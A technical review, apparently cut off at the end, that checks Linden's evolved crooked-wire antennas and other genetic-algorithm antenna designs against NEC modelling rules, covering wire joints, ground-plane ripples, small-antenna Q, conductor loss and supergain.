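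The score was the sum of the squared differences from the average gain, in decibels, so lower was better. NEC-2 calculated the gain at 33 elevation angles for each of 36 azimuths (compass directions). This grid includes the point directly overhead 36 times, once for each azimuth, and its other points are further apart towards the horizon. Uneven gain near the top of the sky therefore raises the score more than equally uneven gain over an equal area lower down.

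In the first runs, Linden used a population of 500 antennas, replaced half of them in each generation and stopped after 90 generations. That allows up to about 23,000 simulations per run. He tried five, six, seven and eight wires. Seven gave the best result and six came close, so he and Altshuler built one six-wire antenna and one seven-wire antenna.

### What the measurements showed

They tested both antennas in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. A horn antenna transmitted a right-hand circularly polarized wave, and they recorded the signal each antenna received along four arcs across the sky, at azimuths of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

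The six-wire antenna had a score of about 450 and a calculated variation of about 5 dB over the required part of the sky. Linden reported that the measured patterns matched the calculated ones very well, although the centre frequency was 1,550 MHz instead of 1,600. He attributed the shift to inexact construction. Building the antenna about 3 per cent too large would produce this shift.

The seven-wire antenna scored about 330. Its calculated gain varied by less than 4 dB, and the measured signal varied by about 6 dB. Both patterns stayed fairly flat from 1,300 to 1,900 MHz, although the algorithm had evaluated designs at only one frequency. Linden inferred that the antenna was not resonant and that its exact dimensions were not critical, which helped because the shapes were hard to build accurately. Altshuler and Linden called the agreement with calculation "excellent" for an antenna they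 described as "somewhat crudely fabricated".

These two antennas were early designs. Later runs produced seven-wire antennas with scores of 223 and 185, but Linden reported measurements only for the two early ones, so the designs that the algorithm had optimised furthest remained untested.

### The effect of the finite ground plane

NEC-2 calculated the pattern over an infinite ground plane, whereas the real ground plane was a square sheet 1.2 metres (about 6.4 wavelengths) on a side. Waves that travel along the sheet reflect from its edges and interfere with the direct radiation, which adds ripples to the pattern. The signal also falls off near the horizon because the sheet ends.

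Linden tested this explanation by simulating the seven-wire antenna over a finite, perfectly conducting plane. He compared three curves for the arc at an azimuth of 90 degrees:

| Source of the pattern | Variation above 10 degrees |
|---|---|
| NEC-2, infinite plane | About 1 dB |
| Measurement | About 5 dB |
| NEC-2, finite plane | Larger than measured, with peaks and dips at similar angles |

The peaks and dips matched in position, which is good evidence that the edges caused the ripples. The finite-plane simulation overstated the size of the ripples, and Linden attributed this to the simulation only approximating the test conditions. He concluded that the finite plane explained most of the difference between the calculated 4 dB and the measured 6 dB.

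He still left the finite plane out of the optimisation, because each simulation would have taken more than a day. His modelling rules for a finite plane require a grid of wires no more than a tenth of a wavelength apart. At that spacing, a plane of this size needs about 8,300 segments, while the antenna has 39. Solving the equations then takes about 190 billion multiplications, instead of about 20,000 for the antenna alone.

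This shortcut limited what later improvements in the score could achieve. Lowering the score from 330 to 185 reduces the typical variation from about 0.5 to 0.4 dB, a change much smaller than the ripples from the edges of the test plane.

### Checking the seven-wire antenna against NEC-2's rules

Linden published the coordinates of the seven-wire antenna and the input file that describes it to NEC-2. The calculations below are not his, but they use his figures. The corners, in millimetres, are:

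| Point | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of wire 1 | −16.6 | 4.5 | 71.4 |
| End of wire 2 | −31.8 | −16.6 | 17.0 |
| End of wire 3 | −31.8 | −28.7 | 77.5 |
| End of wire 4 | −31.8 | 43.9 | 14.0 |
| End of wire 5 | −31.8 | 4.5 | 62.4 |
| End of wire 6 | −10.6 | 37.8 | 86.6 |
| End of wire 7 | −10.6 | 25.7 | 23.0 |

Every wire has a radius of 1 millimetre. Wires 2 to 7 each have just enough segments to keep every segment shorter than a fifteenth of a wavelength. The same rule gives wire 1 six segments.

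| Wire | Length (mm) | Segments | Segment length (mm) | Segment length (wavelengths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4 | 6 | 12.2 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 60.3 | 5 | 12.1 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 5 | 12.3 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 8 | 12.1 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 62.4 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 46.3 | 4 | 11.6 | 0.062 |
| 7 | 64.7 | 6 | 10.8 | 0.058 |

All the segments are shorter than a tenth of a wavelength and more than eight times as long as the wire radius a, so they comfortably meet the usual limits. They do not meet the stricter advice to keep segments to 0.05 wavelengths or less in critical regions. The wire is also thin enough, since 2πa/λ is about 0.034.

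The source is on the lowest segment of wire 1. The next segment has the same length, and so does the mirror image below the ground plane, as NEC-2's source model requires. Every wire has the same radius, so steps in thickness cause no errors.

According to Section II of the user's guide, a horizontal wire should be at least several radii above the ground plane. Apart from the feed, the lowest point of this antenna is 14 millimetres above it, or 14 radii.

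Wires 3, 4 and 5 do not cross, although they all lie in the plane x = −31.8. Among wires that do not share a joint, the closest pair is wires 2 and 4, whose axes are 10 millimetres, or five wire diameters, apart. Current crowding is negligible at that distance.

### The joint between wires 4 and 5

The joints are the weakest part of the model. The last column below gives the smallest distance from a match point beside the joint to the axis of the other wire. This distance must be more than the wire's radius of 1 millimetre.

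| Joint between wires | Angle | Distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 32.7° | 3.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 35.3° | 3.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 37.5° | 3.7 |
| 4 and 5 | 9.7° | 1.01 |
| 5 and 6 | 87.2° | 5.8 |
| 6 and 7 | 49.6° | 4.1 |

Wires 4 and 5 almost double back on each other. Measured from their joint, wire 4 runs along the vector u = (0, −72.6, 63.5) and wire 5 along v = (0, −39.4, 48.4). Their lengths are 96.45 and 62.41 millimetres, so the angle θ between them is given by

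sin θ = |u × v| / (|u| |v|) = 1,011.9 / (96.45 × 62.41) = 0.168

θ = 9.7°

The last segment of wire 4 is 12.06 millimetres long, so its match point is 6.03 millimetres from the joint. Its distance from the axis of wire 5 is

6.03 × 0.168 = 1.01 mm

The match point is therefore only about a hundredth of a millimetre outside wire 5. The first match point on wire 5 is 1.05 millimetres from the axis of wire 4. If the angle had been 0.2 degrees smaller, or the wire 2 per cent thicker, the model would have broken the rule.

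A margin this small has no physical significance. NEC-2 includes the wire's radius when it calculates distance, so for this match point it uses √(1.01² + 1²), or about 1.42 millimetres. The calculated field changes smoothly as the match point moves closer, so a joint that passes by 0.01 millimetres is modelled about as badly as one that fails by the same amount.

The wires themselves overlap even though the match points do not. Two cylinders of radius a that meet at an angle θ overlap for a distance of

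a / tan(θ/2) = 1 / tan(4.84°) = 11.8 mm

from the joint. This is almost the full length of the last segment of wire 4. The axes are also less than two diameters apart for about the first 24 millimetres, or two segments of each wire, which is close enough for current crowding to matter.

Cebik modelled a square loop with thicker and thicker wire, which increased the overlap between the wires at the corners. At a right angle, the overlap extends one radius from the corner. When it covered half a segment, NEC-2 gave a reactance of −92 ohms and NEC-4 gave −102 ohms, while the gains differed by only 0.1 dB. This suggests that an error at a joint affects impedance more than gain, although the figures do not carry over directly to Linden's antenna because Cebik's wire was much thicker relative to the wavelength.

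The model satisfies the rule only because Linden used so few segments, so an engineer could not check this joint by using shorter ones. Dividing wire 5 into six segments instead of five would put the first match point inside the metal of wire 4, 0.87 millimetres from its axis. A segment 0.05 wavelengths long, as advised for critical regions, would put the match point even closer, at 0.79 millimetres.

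### The six-wire antenna

The six-wire antenna has no joint as sharp as this. Altshuler and Linden's patent lists its coordinates with three misprints. Two can be corrected using the 3-millimetre spacing between levels, but the third leaves the sign of one coordinate uncertain. With either sign, the sharpest joint is about 27 degrees, and wires that do not share a joint are more than 20 millimetres apart.

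If its wire also has a radius of 1 millimetre, the main doubt is whether the wire is far enough above the ground plane. One bend and the free end are 4.9 millimetres above it, or about five radii, which is near the lower end of "several". A badly modelled joint could also have shifted the predicted frequency, but this antenna has no very sharp joint to suspect, which makes Linden's explanation of the shift more plausible.

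### The kernel in the input file

Linden's input file contains the card "EK 0", which selects the extended thin-wire kernel, although his caption says it selects the simplest thin-wire approximation. According to *Extended Thin-Wire Kernal (EK)*, the reference page for this card, a zero or a blank turns the extended kernel on and −1 returns to the standard one. The standard kernel is the default if the card is left out.

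The mistake probably had little effect. With segments 11 to 12 times as long as the radius, both kernels are accurate on a straight wire. For Cebik's square loop, the resistances calculated with the two kernels differed by no more than 0.01 ohms at a ratio of 24 and by about 0.4 ohms at a ratio of 5. The card could not have improved the joint between wires 4 and 5 either, since NEC-2 always uses the standard kernel at bends.

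### What agreement with measurement shows about the joint

The measurements support NEC-2's prediction of the overall pattern. If the sharp joint had badly distorted the currents throughout the antenna, the calculated and measured patterns would probably have differed by more than the finite ground plane can explain.

They are much weaker evidence about the joint itself. The current calculated by NEC-2 could be accurate elsewhere but substantially wrong at the joint without much effect on the pattern. The two segments that meet there make up only about 5 per cent of the antenna's 465-millimetre length. Current flows towards the joint along one wire and away along the other, so close to the joint the two currents are nearly equal and opposite, and their radiation largely cancels.

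The built antenna probably differed from the model here as well. If two bare wires of this thickness meet at 9.7 degrees, they touch for about the first 12 millimetres. Current could then cross between them before reaching the tip of the fold, shortening its path by up to 24 millimetres. In NEC-2's model, the current travels all the way to the joint and back. If the wires did touch like this, the agreement shows that the pattern depends little on the details of the joint, not that NEC-2 modelled them correctly.

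The measurements also would not have revealed a uniform error in gain, which the score ignored too, because Linden reported only relative patterns for this antenna. He did not compare the calculated and measured impedance of the crooked-wire antennas, although he cited Austin and Fourie in his list of NEC-2's limits to warn that impedance is harder to calculate accurately than the pattern.

Finally, the test was too imprecise to isolate a small modelling error. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory cautions in its validation manual for NEC-5 that, unless experimenters take great care, differences between the physical antenna and the model often cause larger errors than the numerical method. Linden and Altshuler's antenna was roughly made, and the ground plane caused ripples of several decibels, so an error of a few tenths of a decibel from the joint would have been invisible.

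### Did the encoding keep every design within the rules?

Linden recommends building constraints into a genetic algorithm's encoding so that invalid designs cannot arise. He says he did this for the antennas he optimised and that "all possible individuals met the constraints". This is true of the limits on size and number of wires, because no combination of 105 digits can produce an eighth wire or a corner outside the box. No wire can be longer than the box's diagonal, about 0.87 wavelengths.

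But Linden also tells engineers to include the simulator's limits among the constraints, and the crooked-wire encoding did not enforce all of them. Neighbouring points were 3 millimetres apart, so a wire could be as short as three times its radius. The encoding also allowed sharp joints. If the wires pointed in random directions, about 4 per cent of seven-wire designs would have a joint too sharp for 12-millimetre segments. The true share is probably higher, because the box restricts the directions wires can take.

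The wires could also cross. A seven-wire antenna has 15 pairs of wires that do not share a joint. If each pair has about a 2 per cent chance of touching, roughly a quarter of random designs contain at least one unintended contact.

A single mutation could have created a crossing in the antenna that Linden and Altshuler built. The y coordinate at the end of wire 5 is 4.5 millimetres, which is level 17 counting from zero, or 10001 in ordinary binary. Flipping the first digit gives 00001, which moves the end to about −43.8 millimetres. Wire 5 would pass through wire 3, and the crossing would be in the middle of a segment on each wire. NEC-2 would calculate a score for this design without reporting an error.

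## Are very small evolved antennas more exposed to modelling error?

Linden's crooked-wire antennas filled a cube half a wavelength wide. Later Air Force work fitted evolved antennas into cubes a twentieth of a wavelength wide or less, with at most a thousandth of the volume. The wires are closer together in these antennas, which increases the risk of modelling error. Any error also matters more, because a small antenna works only over a narrow band of frequencies. But the few comparisons with measurement don't show NEC failing badly on small antennas. They suggest that a more likely source of error is power lost as heat, which a model ignores if it assumes perfect metal.

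### Why the wires come closer

A wire antenna needs a certain length of wire to resonate, that is, to have zero reactance at the working frequency. O'Donnell, Altshuler and Best report in *The Significance of Genetic Representation in Genetic Antenna Design* that Altshuler's small evolved antennas usually contained 0.25 to 0.35 wavelengths of wire, whatever the size of the cube enclosing them. A smaller cube must therefore hold about the same length of wire, folded into more and shorter pieces.

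The table below estimates the effect for 225 millimetres of wire, which is 0.3 wavelengths at 400 MHz. It assumes a wire diameter of 2.4 millimetres, the size of the brass tubing in some of Altshuler's later antennas. If the wire ran in parallel rows spread evenly through a cube of side s, neighbouring rows would be about √(s³/L) apart, where L is the total length of wire.

| Side of cube (wavelengths) | Side (mm) | Fewest straight wires | Average spacing (mm) | Spacing ÷ diameter |
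|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 72 | 2 | 41 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 4 | 15 | 6.4 |
| 0.026 | 19 | 7 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Halving the cube's width divides the average spacing between wires by 2.8. In the smallest cube, this spacing is close to two wire diameters, the distance below which current crowding becomes a serious error. A crooked antenna does not spread its wire evenly, so some of its wires would be closer than that. Each extra bend also adds a joint where two wires may meet at a sharp angle.

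Short segments are less of a problem. Seven equal wires in the smallest cube would each be 32 millimetres long, so an engineer could divide each into three segments that are still more than eight times as long as the wire's radius. Only wires much shorter than average would break the limit. O'Donnell and colleagues note that each straight piece had to be longer than NEC's minimum segment for the wire's diameter, but they mention no minimum distance between wires.

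An antenna can also become electrically smaller without changing shape. In *An Electrically Small Multi-Frequency Genetic Antenna Immersed in a Dielectric Powder*, Altshuler and O'Donnell (2011) surrounded a genetic antenna with a powder that shortens radio waves. This reduced the antenna's electrical size from about a twentieth of a wavelength to less than a fiftieth, while the distance between the wires stayed the same.

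### Quality factor and bandwidth

The quality factor, Q, compares the energy stored in the fields around an antenna with the power it loses:

Q = 2πfW / P

Here f is the resonant frequency, W is the stored energy and P is the power lost through radiation and heat. A high Q means a narrow bandwidth. If the antenna is perfectly matched at resonance, its VSWR stays below 2 over a bandwidth of about 0.71f/Q.

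Small antennas have a high Q because they store a lot of energy for each watt they radiate. L. J. Chu worked out the lower limit in 1948. For a simple lossless antenna inside a sphere of radius r, it is

Q_min = 1/(kr) + 1/(kr)³

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For a very small antenna the second term dominates, so halving the size multiplies the minimum Q by almost eight.

Altshuler (2002), in *Electrically small self-resonant wire antennas optimized using a genetic algorithm*, searched for wire shapes that resonate without a matching circuit and make the best use of a given cube. The antennas had two to ten straight wires and worked near 400 MHz. As the cube shrank from 0.096 to 0.026 wavelengths, the calculated Q rose from 15.8 to 590. The measured Q ranged from 16.0 to 134 for cubes of 0.093 to 0.037 wavelengths.

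The values of 590 and 134 belong to cubes of different sizes, so the gap between them is not an error in NEC. Dividing each Q by Chu's minimum allows a rough comparison. The minimum here assumes that the cube stands on a ground plane and that the sphere also encloses its mirror image:

| Result | Side of cube (wavelengths) | Q | Minimum Q | Q ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 0.096 | 15.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
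| Measured | 0.093 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Measured | 0.037 | 134 | 47 | 2.9 |
| Calculated | 0.026 | 590 | 130 | 4.5 |

For the larger antennas, the measured and calculated Q agree well. At 0.037 wavelengths, the trend in the calculated values suggests a Q of about 190 to 215, so the measured 134 looks low. Heat loss is a likely reason, because it lowers Q and widens the bandwidth. If the calculation ignored loss and loss explains the whole difference, this antenna radiated about two-thirds of the power it accepted. The estimate is rough because the ratio of Q to its minimum possible value can vary with the antenna's shape.

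With a Q of 590, the usable band at 400 MHz is only about 0.5 MHz wide. A quarter-millimetre error in 225 millimetres of wire would shift the resonance by about that much. Linden estimated that his scale-model Yagis were accurate to half a millimetre, so an antenna built to that standard could miss its band even if NEC's prediction were exact.

### A small antenna checked against NEC's limits

*An Electrically Small Inductive-Loaded Planar Antenna* (Altshuler, 2009) gives dimensions and matched measurements for three small antennas. Altshuler designed them by varying the dimensions in NEC-4 rather than with a genetic algorithm, but they pose the same modelling problem. Each has a wire folded in two parallel layers, with a coil at the end to lower the resonant frequency and a sloping post to match it to a 50-ohm cable. After building the antennas, he repeated the simulations with dimensions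 close to those of the finished versions.

| Length and height (cm) | Frequency of best match, calculated / measured (MHz) | Lowest VSWR, calculated / measured | Bandwidth for VSWR below 2, calculated / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 5.1 | 325 / 321 | 1.10 / 1.16 | 1.1% / 1.5% |
| 7.15 × 4.1 | 349 / 359 | 1.23 / 1.22 | 0.8% / 0.9% |
| 9.1 × 3.0 | 354 / 354 | 1.29 / 1.04 | 0.4% / 1.0% |

The last antenna has the tightest geometry. Its tubing has a radius of 1.19 millimetres, and the two layers are 7 millimetres apart. The calculations below use these figures:

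| Quantity | Value | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of parallel wires | 2.9 diameters | above about 2 |
| Longest possible segment on the wire joining the layers | 5.9 radii | above 8 for 1% field error, above 2 for reasonable current |
| Height of that wire above the ground plane | 3.4 radii | at least several |
| 2πa/λ | 0.009 | below about 0.08 |

The joining wire is 7 millimetres long, so even a single segment is shorter than the stricter minimum length. But it is longer than five radii, the length below which Burke found that accuracy declines. The parallel wires are far enough apart to keep the error from current crowding below 2 per cent.

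This antenna nevertheless matched its predicted frequency best, so the results give no sign that close spacing caused errors in NEC-4's predictions. They do not rule out a small error, because an error in modelling the coil could hide one in modelling the wires. The coil strongly affects the resonant frequency, and the model treated it as a point although the real one was about a centimetre long.

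The second antenna better illustrates why a high Q matters. Its predicted frequency, 349 MHz, was wrong by less than 3 per cent. An error of that size would hardly affect a broadband design such as Linden's seven-wire antenna, but it was about three times this antenna's whole bandwidth. At 349 MHz, the finished antenna would reflect roughly 80 per cent of the power fed to it.

### When half an ohm matters

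Small antennas also have a low radiation resistance, the part of the input resistance that accounts for radiated power. Over a ground plane, a resonant antenna of height h fed at its base has at most about

R_rad = 160π² (h/λ)²

This gives 15 ohms at a height of 0.096 wavelengths, 4 ohms at 0.05 and 1 ohm at 0.026. The actual value depends on how much of the current flows vertically, because the ground plane largely cancels the radiation from horizontal currents. Best (2004) found in *A discussion on the properties of electrically small self-resonant wire antennas* that the resonant properties depend directly on the antenna's effective height and volume, which the wire's length and geometry determine.

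On a 50-ohm cable, raising the resistance of a resonant antenna from 1 to 1.5 ohms lowers the VSWR from 50 to 33. An error of half an ohm, unimportant in an ordinary antenna, can therefore look like a large improvement.

O'Donnell and colleagues scored antennas in this range on VSWR alone, where lower is better. They compared encodings for a cube 0.05 wavelengths wide. One listed the coordinates of each bend, as Linden's had. Another divided the wire into many equal pieces and specified how far each piece turned from the direction of the one before. The turn-based encoding reached a VSWR about a third lower in NEC-4 simulations, but the team had not confirmed this by measurement.

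The improvement may be real. An encoding based on turns can produce smooth coils that a few straight wires cannot reproduce, and its antennas all resonated within 1 per cent of the target frequency, whereas the others missed by up to 40 per cent. But it also used shorter segments. The example drawn in the paper has about 30 pieces. If the total length was 0.3 wavelengths, each piece was about 7.5 millimetres long at 400 MHz, and the wire's radius had to be below 0.94 millimetres to meet the stricter segment limit, but the paper does not give the radius. Without a measurement, we cannot tell whether the new encoding found better antennas or NEC-4 slightly overestimated their resistance.

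### Broken rules and idealisations

An antenna can disappoint even if its design follows NEC's rules. If a design breaks the rules, for example because wires cross in the middle of a segment or run too close together, NEC may calculate the wrong currents for the antenna described in the input file. But NEC can also calculate the right currents for an antenna that nobody can build, such as one made of metal with no resistance. Linden's sample file contains no card for the resistance of the wire, so NEC-2 treats the metal as a perfect conductor.

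The two problems need different checks. The average gain test can reveal many broken rules, but a lossless antenna will pass it if the radiated and input powers correctly balance. Using shorter segments does not help either, because the solution for the lossless model is already accurate. The remedy is to specify the metal's conductivity and rerun the simulation, which shows how much power the wires lose but would not correct a bad crossing.

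For larger antennas, the power lost to the wire's resistance is usually negligible. In the smallest cube, 225 millimetres of copper wire 2.4 millimetres thick would add about 0.08 ohms, allowing for the current falling towards the free end. With a radiation resistance of 1 ohm at most, the antenna would lose at least 7 per cent of its power. Wire a quarter as thick would leave more space between neighbouring wires and satisfy NEC's rules more easily, but the antenna would lose at least 23 per cent of its power.

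Altshuler's three antennas from 2009 may show the same effect. All three had wider measured bandwidths than calculated, which heat loss would cause. The lowest antenna's measured bandwidth was two and a half times the calculated value. If loss caused the whole difference, that antenna radiated only about 40 per cent of the power, and its gain was 4 dB lower than predicted. Rounding and a better match at resonance probably account for some of the difference. Altshuler checked the calculated impedances against measurements but not the gain, so his results would not have revealed the loss directly.

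### Supergain

The extreme case is supergain, in which a small antenna gets high gain from strong currents whose fields largely cancel. Linden explains that these antennas store a lot of energy in nearby fields. With perfect conductors, maintaining these fields takes no power, but the resistance of real metal limits them.

Two short parallel wires with equal and opposite currents show how this works. Their fields cancel completely in some directions and only partly in others, which makes the pair more directional than one wire. When they are much less than a wavelength apart, their directivity is about 3.75 (5.7 dBi), compared with 1.5 (1.8 dBi) for a single short wire, and it hardly changes as they move closer. The currents must grow to make up for the cancellation, though, so for the same radiated power the heat loss rises with the inverse square of the spacing. If a single wire loses 1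 watt for every 100 it radiates, the results are:

| Antenna | Gain with perfect metal (dBi) | Gain with real metal (dBi) |
|---|---|---|
| Single wire | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Pair 0.05 wavelengths apart | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Pair 0.025 wavelengths apart | 5.7 | 0.9 |

At 400 MHz, 0.025 wavelengths is 19 millimetres, or about eight diameters of Altshuler's tubing. The pair meets the rules on spacing, and NEC would calculate its lossless gain correctly. A genetic algorithm that simulated only lossless metal would rank the pair far above the single wire, although the real pair performs worse.

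Linden uses a formula from Chu's paper to recognise supergain: an antenna is in supergain if its gain, as a ratio, exceeds twice its largest dimension in wavelengths. For his Yagi with a boom of 5.16 wavelengths, he calculated a limit of 10.37, or 10.16 dB. The antenna's gain was about 17 dB, nearly five times the limit as a power ratio, and measurements on a scale model confirmed this. Linden concluded that real antennas can have a modest amount of supergain.

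The formula is probably too strict for a Yagi. Chu's paper concerns omnidirectional antennas, which radiate equally in all horizontal directions, while a Yagi concentrates its power in one direction. Roger Harrington's later benchmark for directional antennas, (kr)² + 2kr, gives almost 25 dB for an antenna of this size, so by that standard the Yagi was not in supergain. The earlier formula is also too strict for small antennas. It gives a half-wave dipole a limit of 1, but the dipole's gain is 1.64. Exceeding the formula's limit is a reason to repeat the simulation with the properties of real metal, but it does not prove that the gain is false.

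### Including efficiency in the score

Loss can distort a search even when the simulation includes it. Heat loss widens an antenna's bandwidth, so a score based only on bandwidth favours lossy antennas. Choo, Rogers and Ling (2002), in *Design of electrically small wire antennas using genetic algorithm*, noted that Altshuler had optimised bandwidth for a given size, and that shrinking an antenna also affects its efficiency, the share of input power it radiates. They therefore took both bandwidth and efficiency into account.

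A simulation with perfect metal leaves out conductor losses, which matter most when comparing designs that are otherwise similar. A comparison by M. C. Walden, summarised in Plextek's *Electrically small monopoles*, found that a zigzag fractal monopole and a straight one of equal height, tuned with added reactance, had similar Q and VSWR. Such antennas perform comparably when they are ideal and lossless, so conductor losses and ease of construction should guide the choice between them.

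Choo, Rogers and Ling (2005), in *Design of Electrically Small Wire Antennas Using a Pareto Genetic Algorithm*, extended the approach to bandwidth, efficiency and size together. A Pareto algorithm looks for designs that no other design beats on every goal, instead of combining the goals into one score in which a wide bandwidth could hide a poor efficiency. The team used NEC to simulate antennas made of several joined wires, compared the results with the fundamental limit for small antennas, and built and measured several designs. They describe the "geometrical filter" they used as a way to make the search efficient, not as a safeguard for NEC's accuracy.

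## Which geometry constraints did designers add, and do they work?

Some designers chose an encoding that cannot produce bad geometry. Others tested each candidate before simulating it, or left the geometry free and adjusted the score. Constraints in the encoding are the most reliable, because no mutation can violate them, but they exclude the most designs. The evidence that any of these methods prevents false gain is mostly indirect, and two studies that used them still report implausibly large gains.

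### Encodings that exclude bad geometry

Linden preferred to build constraints into the encoding. He illustrated the method with two numbers, X and Y, that must add up to less than 35. Each string encodes X and the fraction of the remainder that goes to Y. The string (15, 0.4) then gives Y = 0.4 × (35 − 15) = 8, and no string can produce a sum above the limit. The same method can limit an antenna's height or total wire length. Crossings are harder to exclude because they depend on the positions of all four ends of the two wires.

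A lattice of allowed points, like the one for Linden's crooked-wire antennas, does not prevent wire segments from crossing. A coarser lattice would not help, since the two diagonals of any lattice square cross at its centre. Fixing the segment length, as Linden did for his tree antennas, keeps every segment within the length limits but has no effect on crossings.

*Design of Convoluted Wire Antennas Using A Genetic Algorithm* (Chuprin, Batchelor and Parker, University of Kent, 2001) avoids crossings by having the algorithm choose wires from a flat grid. The grid has 10 by 10 square cells, made up of 220 short wires. One bit switches each wire on or off, and a few more select the wire to feed. Wires can touch only at their ends, where NEC-2 connects them, so the model has the same connections as a printed antenna.

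The grid also satisfies most of NEC-2's other rules. For the designs at 1,800 MHz it was 83 millimetres on a side, and the wires had a radius of 1 millimetre. With one segment per wire, these dimensions give:

| Quantity | Value on the grid | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Segment length (wavelengths) | 0.05 | below 0.1, or 0.05 in critical regions |
| Segment length ÷ radius | 8.3 | above 8 for 1% field error |
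| Closest parallel wires (diameters) | 4.2 | above about 2 |
| Sharpest joint | 90° | above 14° |
| Circumference of smallest loop (wavelengths) | 0.2 | above about 0.1 |

The team then looked for small antennas by adding the operating frequency to the score, where lower was better. On a grid of about the same size, the algorithm found an antenna that worked at 600 MHz. At that frequency a single cell is about 0.06 wavelengths around, which is below the limit for small loops. An encoding can therefore satisfy the rules at one frequency and break them at a lower one, and here lower frequencies improved the score. The calculated gain of 1.7 dBi is normal for a very short dipole, so there is no sign of false gain, but the team built none of the antennas.

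Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) used a different restriction for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, they evolved one arm of the antenna and made three copies of it, rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The whole antenna had to fit within 15.24 centimetres in height and diameter. In the version with branching arms, each arm also had to stay within its own quadrant. Their stated reason for the quadrant rule was symmetry, not the simulator, but the rule also keeps an arm from crossing its copies.

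It does not stop the branches of one arm from crossing each other, or neighbouring arms from meeting at a sharp angle. All four arms start at the top of a short vertical feed wire. If the first wire of each arm leans at an angle δ from the vertical, the angle ψ between neighbouring arms is given by

cos ψ = cos² δ

At a lean of 10 degrees, the arms meet at only 14 degrees.

Drawing commands offer more freedom. Comisky, Yu and Koza (2000) used a "turtle", a point that lays down wire as it moves. A turtle that can turn may cross its own path unless the program checks for this. In later work on loaded dipoles, Koza and colleagues let the turtle move only along a straight line, which makes crossings impossible.

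The most restrictive approach is to fix the type of antenna and vary only its dimensions. *Evolving Better Antennas*, a tutorial for the commercial simulator AN-SOF, does this with a genetic algorithm that writes NEC files. Its example varies the lengths and spacings of the elements in a three-element Yagi. Pitzer's 2006 thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *A Platform for Antenna Optimization with Numerical Electromagnetics Code*, used NEC-4 to optimise Yagis and log-periodic arrays, both of which are rows of parallel rods.

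A Yagi's parallel rods cannot cross, but they can come too close together. Pitzer wanted high gain, low VSWR and a short antenna, and shortening a Yagi brings its rods closer. He reports that his Yagis exceeded earlier designs by as much as 40 dB. A gain increase that large in the main beam is not credible. The Yagi that Lohn, Kraus and colleagues designed for the same frequencies had a gain of about 12.5 dB. By Harrington's benchmark, another 40 dB would require an antenna more than 130 wavelengths across.

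Pitzer compared gains in one fixed direction, so the figure may reflect only an earlier design that radiated very weakly that way in his model. If the figure refers to the main beam, the false gain is far larger than in Linden's trees.

### Checks before the simulation

Linden did not allow wires to cross in his flat multi-chromosome antennas. When a wire would have crossed another, the program left out only that wire instead of rejecting the whole design. The omitted wire stayed in the chromosome and could reappear in a child that lacked the wire blocking it. Of these constraints, this is the only one whose designer explicitly gave NEC's limitations as the reason.

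Casula and Mazzarella rejected any antenna whose elements intersected or came too close together, but they do not state the minimum distance or how many antennas they discarded. The check apparently did not cover segment length. In their sample geometry, the segments are only 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as the wire's radius. This meets the looser limit for NEC-2's default kernel but not the stricter limit for 1 per cent field error.

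A fuller check can combine the limits for segments, spacing and joints. The table gives a minimum version and a stricter one for wires of equal radius a, where Δ is the segment length, λ the wavelength and θ the angle at a joint:

| Test | Minimum version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Wire thickness | 2πa/λ below 0.08 | same |
| Segment length | from 2a to 0.1λ | from 8a to 0.05λ |
| Distance between centre lines of unjoined wires | more than 2a | at least 4a |
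| Angle between joined wires | sin θ greater than 2a/Δ | Δ sin(θ/2) at least 4a |
| Distance from a match point to another wire's centre line | more than a | same |

The program first divides each wire into the smallest number of segments that satisfies the upper limit on length, then checks the lower limit. If the two segments at a joint differ in length, the program uses the shorter one in the angle tests. The sine test applies only to angles up to 90 degrees, because at wider angles the point on the other wire nearest the segment's midpoint is the joint, half a segment away.

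To find the distance between two wires, let one start at P₀ and run along the vector u, and the other start at Q₀ and run along v. With w = P₀ − Q₀, the program calculates

A = u·u, B = u·v, C = v·v, D = u·w, E = v·w

s = (BE − CD) / (AC − B²)

t = (AE − BD) / (AC − B²)

The closest points on the two centre lines are a fraction s of the way along the first wire and t along the second. If both fractions are between 0 and 1, the distance is

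d = |w + su − tv|

If either fraction is outside that range, or the wires are parallel, the shortest distance involves the end of a wire. The program then calculates the distance from each of the four ends to the other wire and takes the smallest. For a point p and the wire starting at Q₀, it uses

t = (p − Q₀)·v / (v·v)

If the result is negative, t becomes 0, and if it is greater than 1, t becomes 1. The distance is then |p − Q₀ − tv|. The same formula gives the distance from a match point to another wire.

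Wires 2 and 4 of Linden's seven-wire antenna, its closest unjoined pair, show how this works. In millimetres:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| P₀, start of wire 2 | (−16.6, 4.5, 71.4) |
| u | (−15.2, −21.1, −54.4) |
| Q₀, start of wire 4 | (−31.8, −28.7, 77.5) |
| v | (0, 72.6, −63.5) |
| w | (15.2, 33.2, −6.1) |

The products are A = 3,636, B = 1,923, C = 9,303, D = −600 and E = 2,798, which give s = 0.364 and t = 0.376. Both are between 0 and 1, so the closest points lie within the wires:

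d = |(9.7, −1.8, −2.0)| = 10.0 mm

The wires have a radius of 1 millimetre, so the pair passes even the stricter test, which requires 4 millimetres. The single mutation that would have sent wire 5 through wire 3 gives a distance of zero in the same formula, so the check would reject the design.

Checking the 15 unjoined pairs and six joints in a seven-wire antenna takes far less time than a NEC simulation. If the antenna is over a ground plane, the program should also test each wire against the mirror images of the others and require every wire except the feed to be several wire radii above the plane.

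### Penalties and other changes to the score

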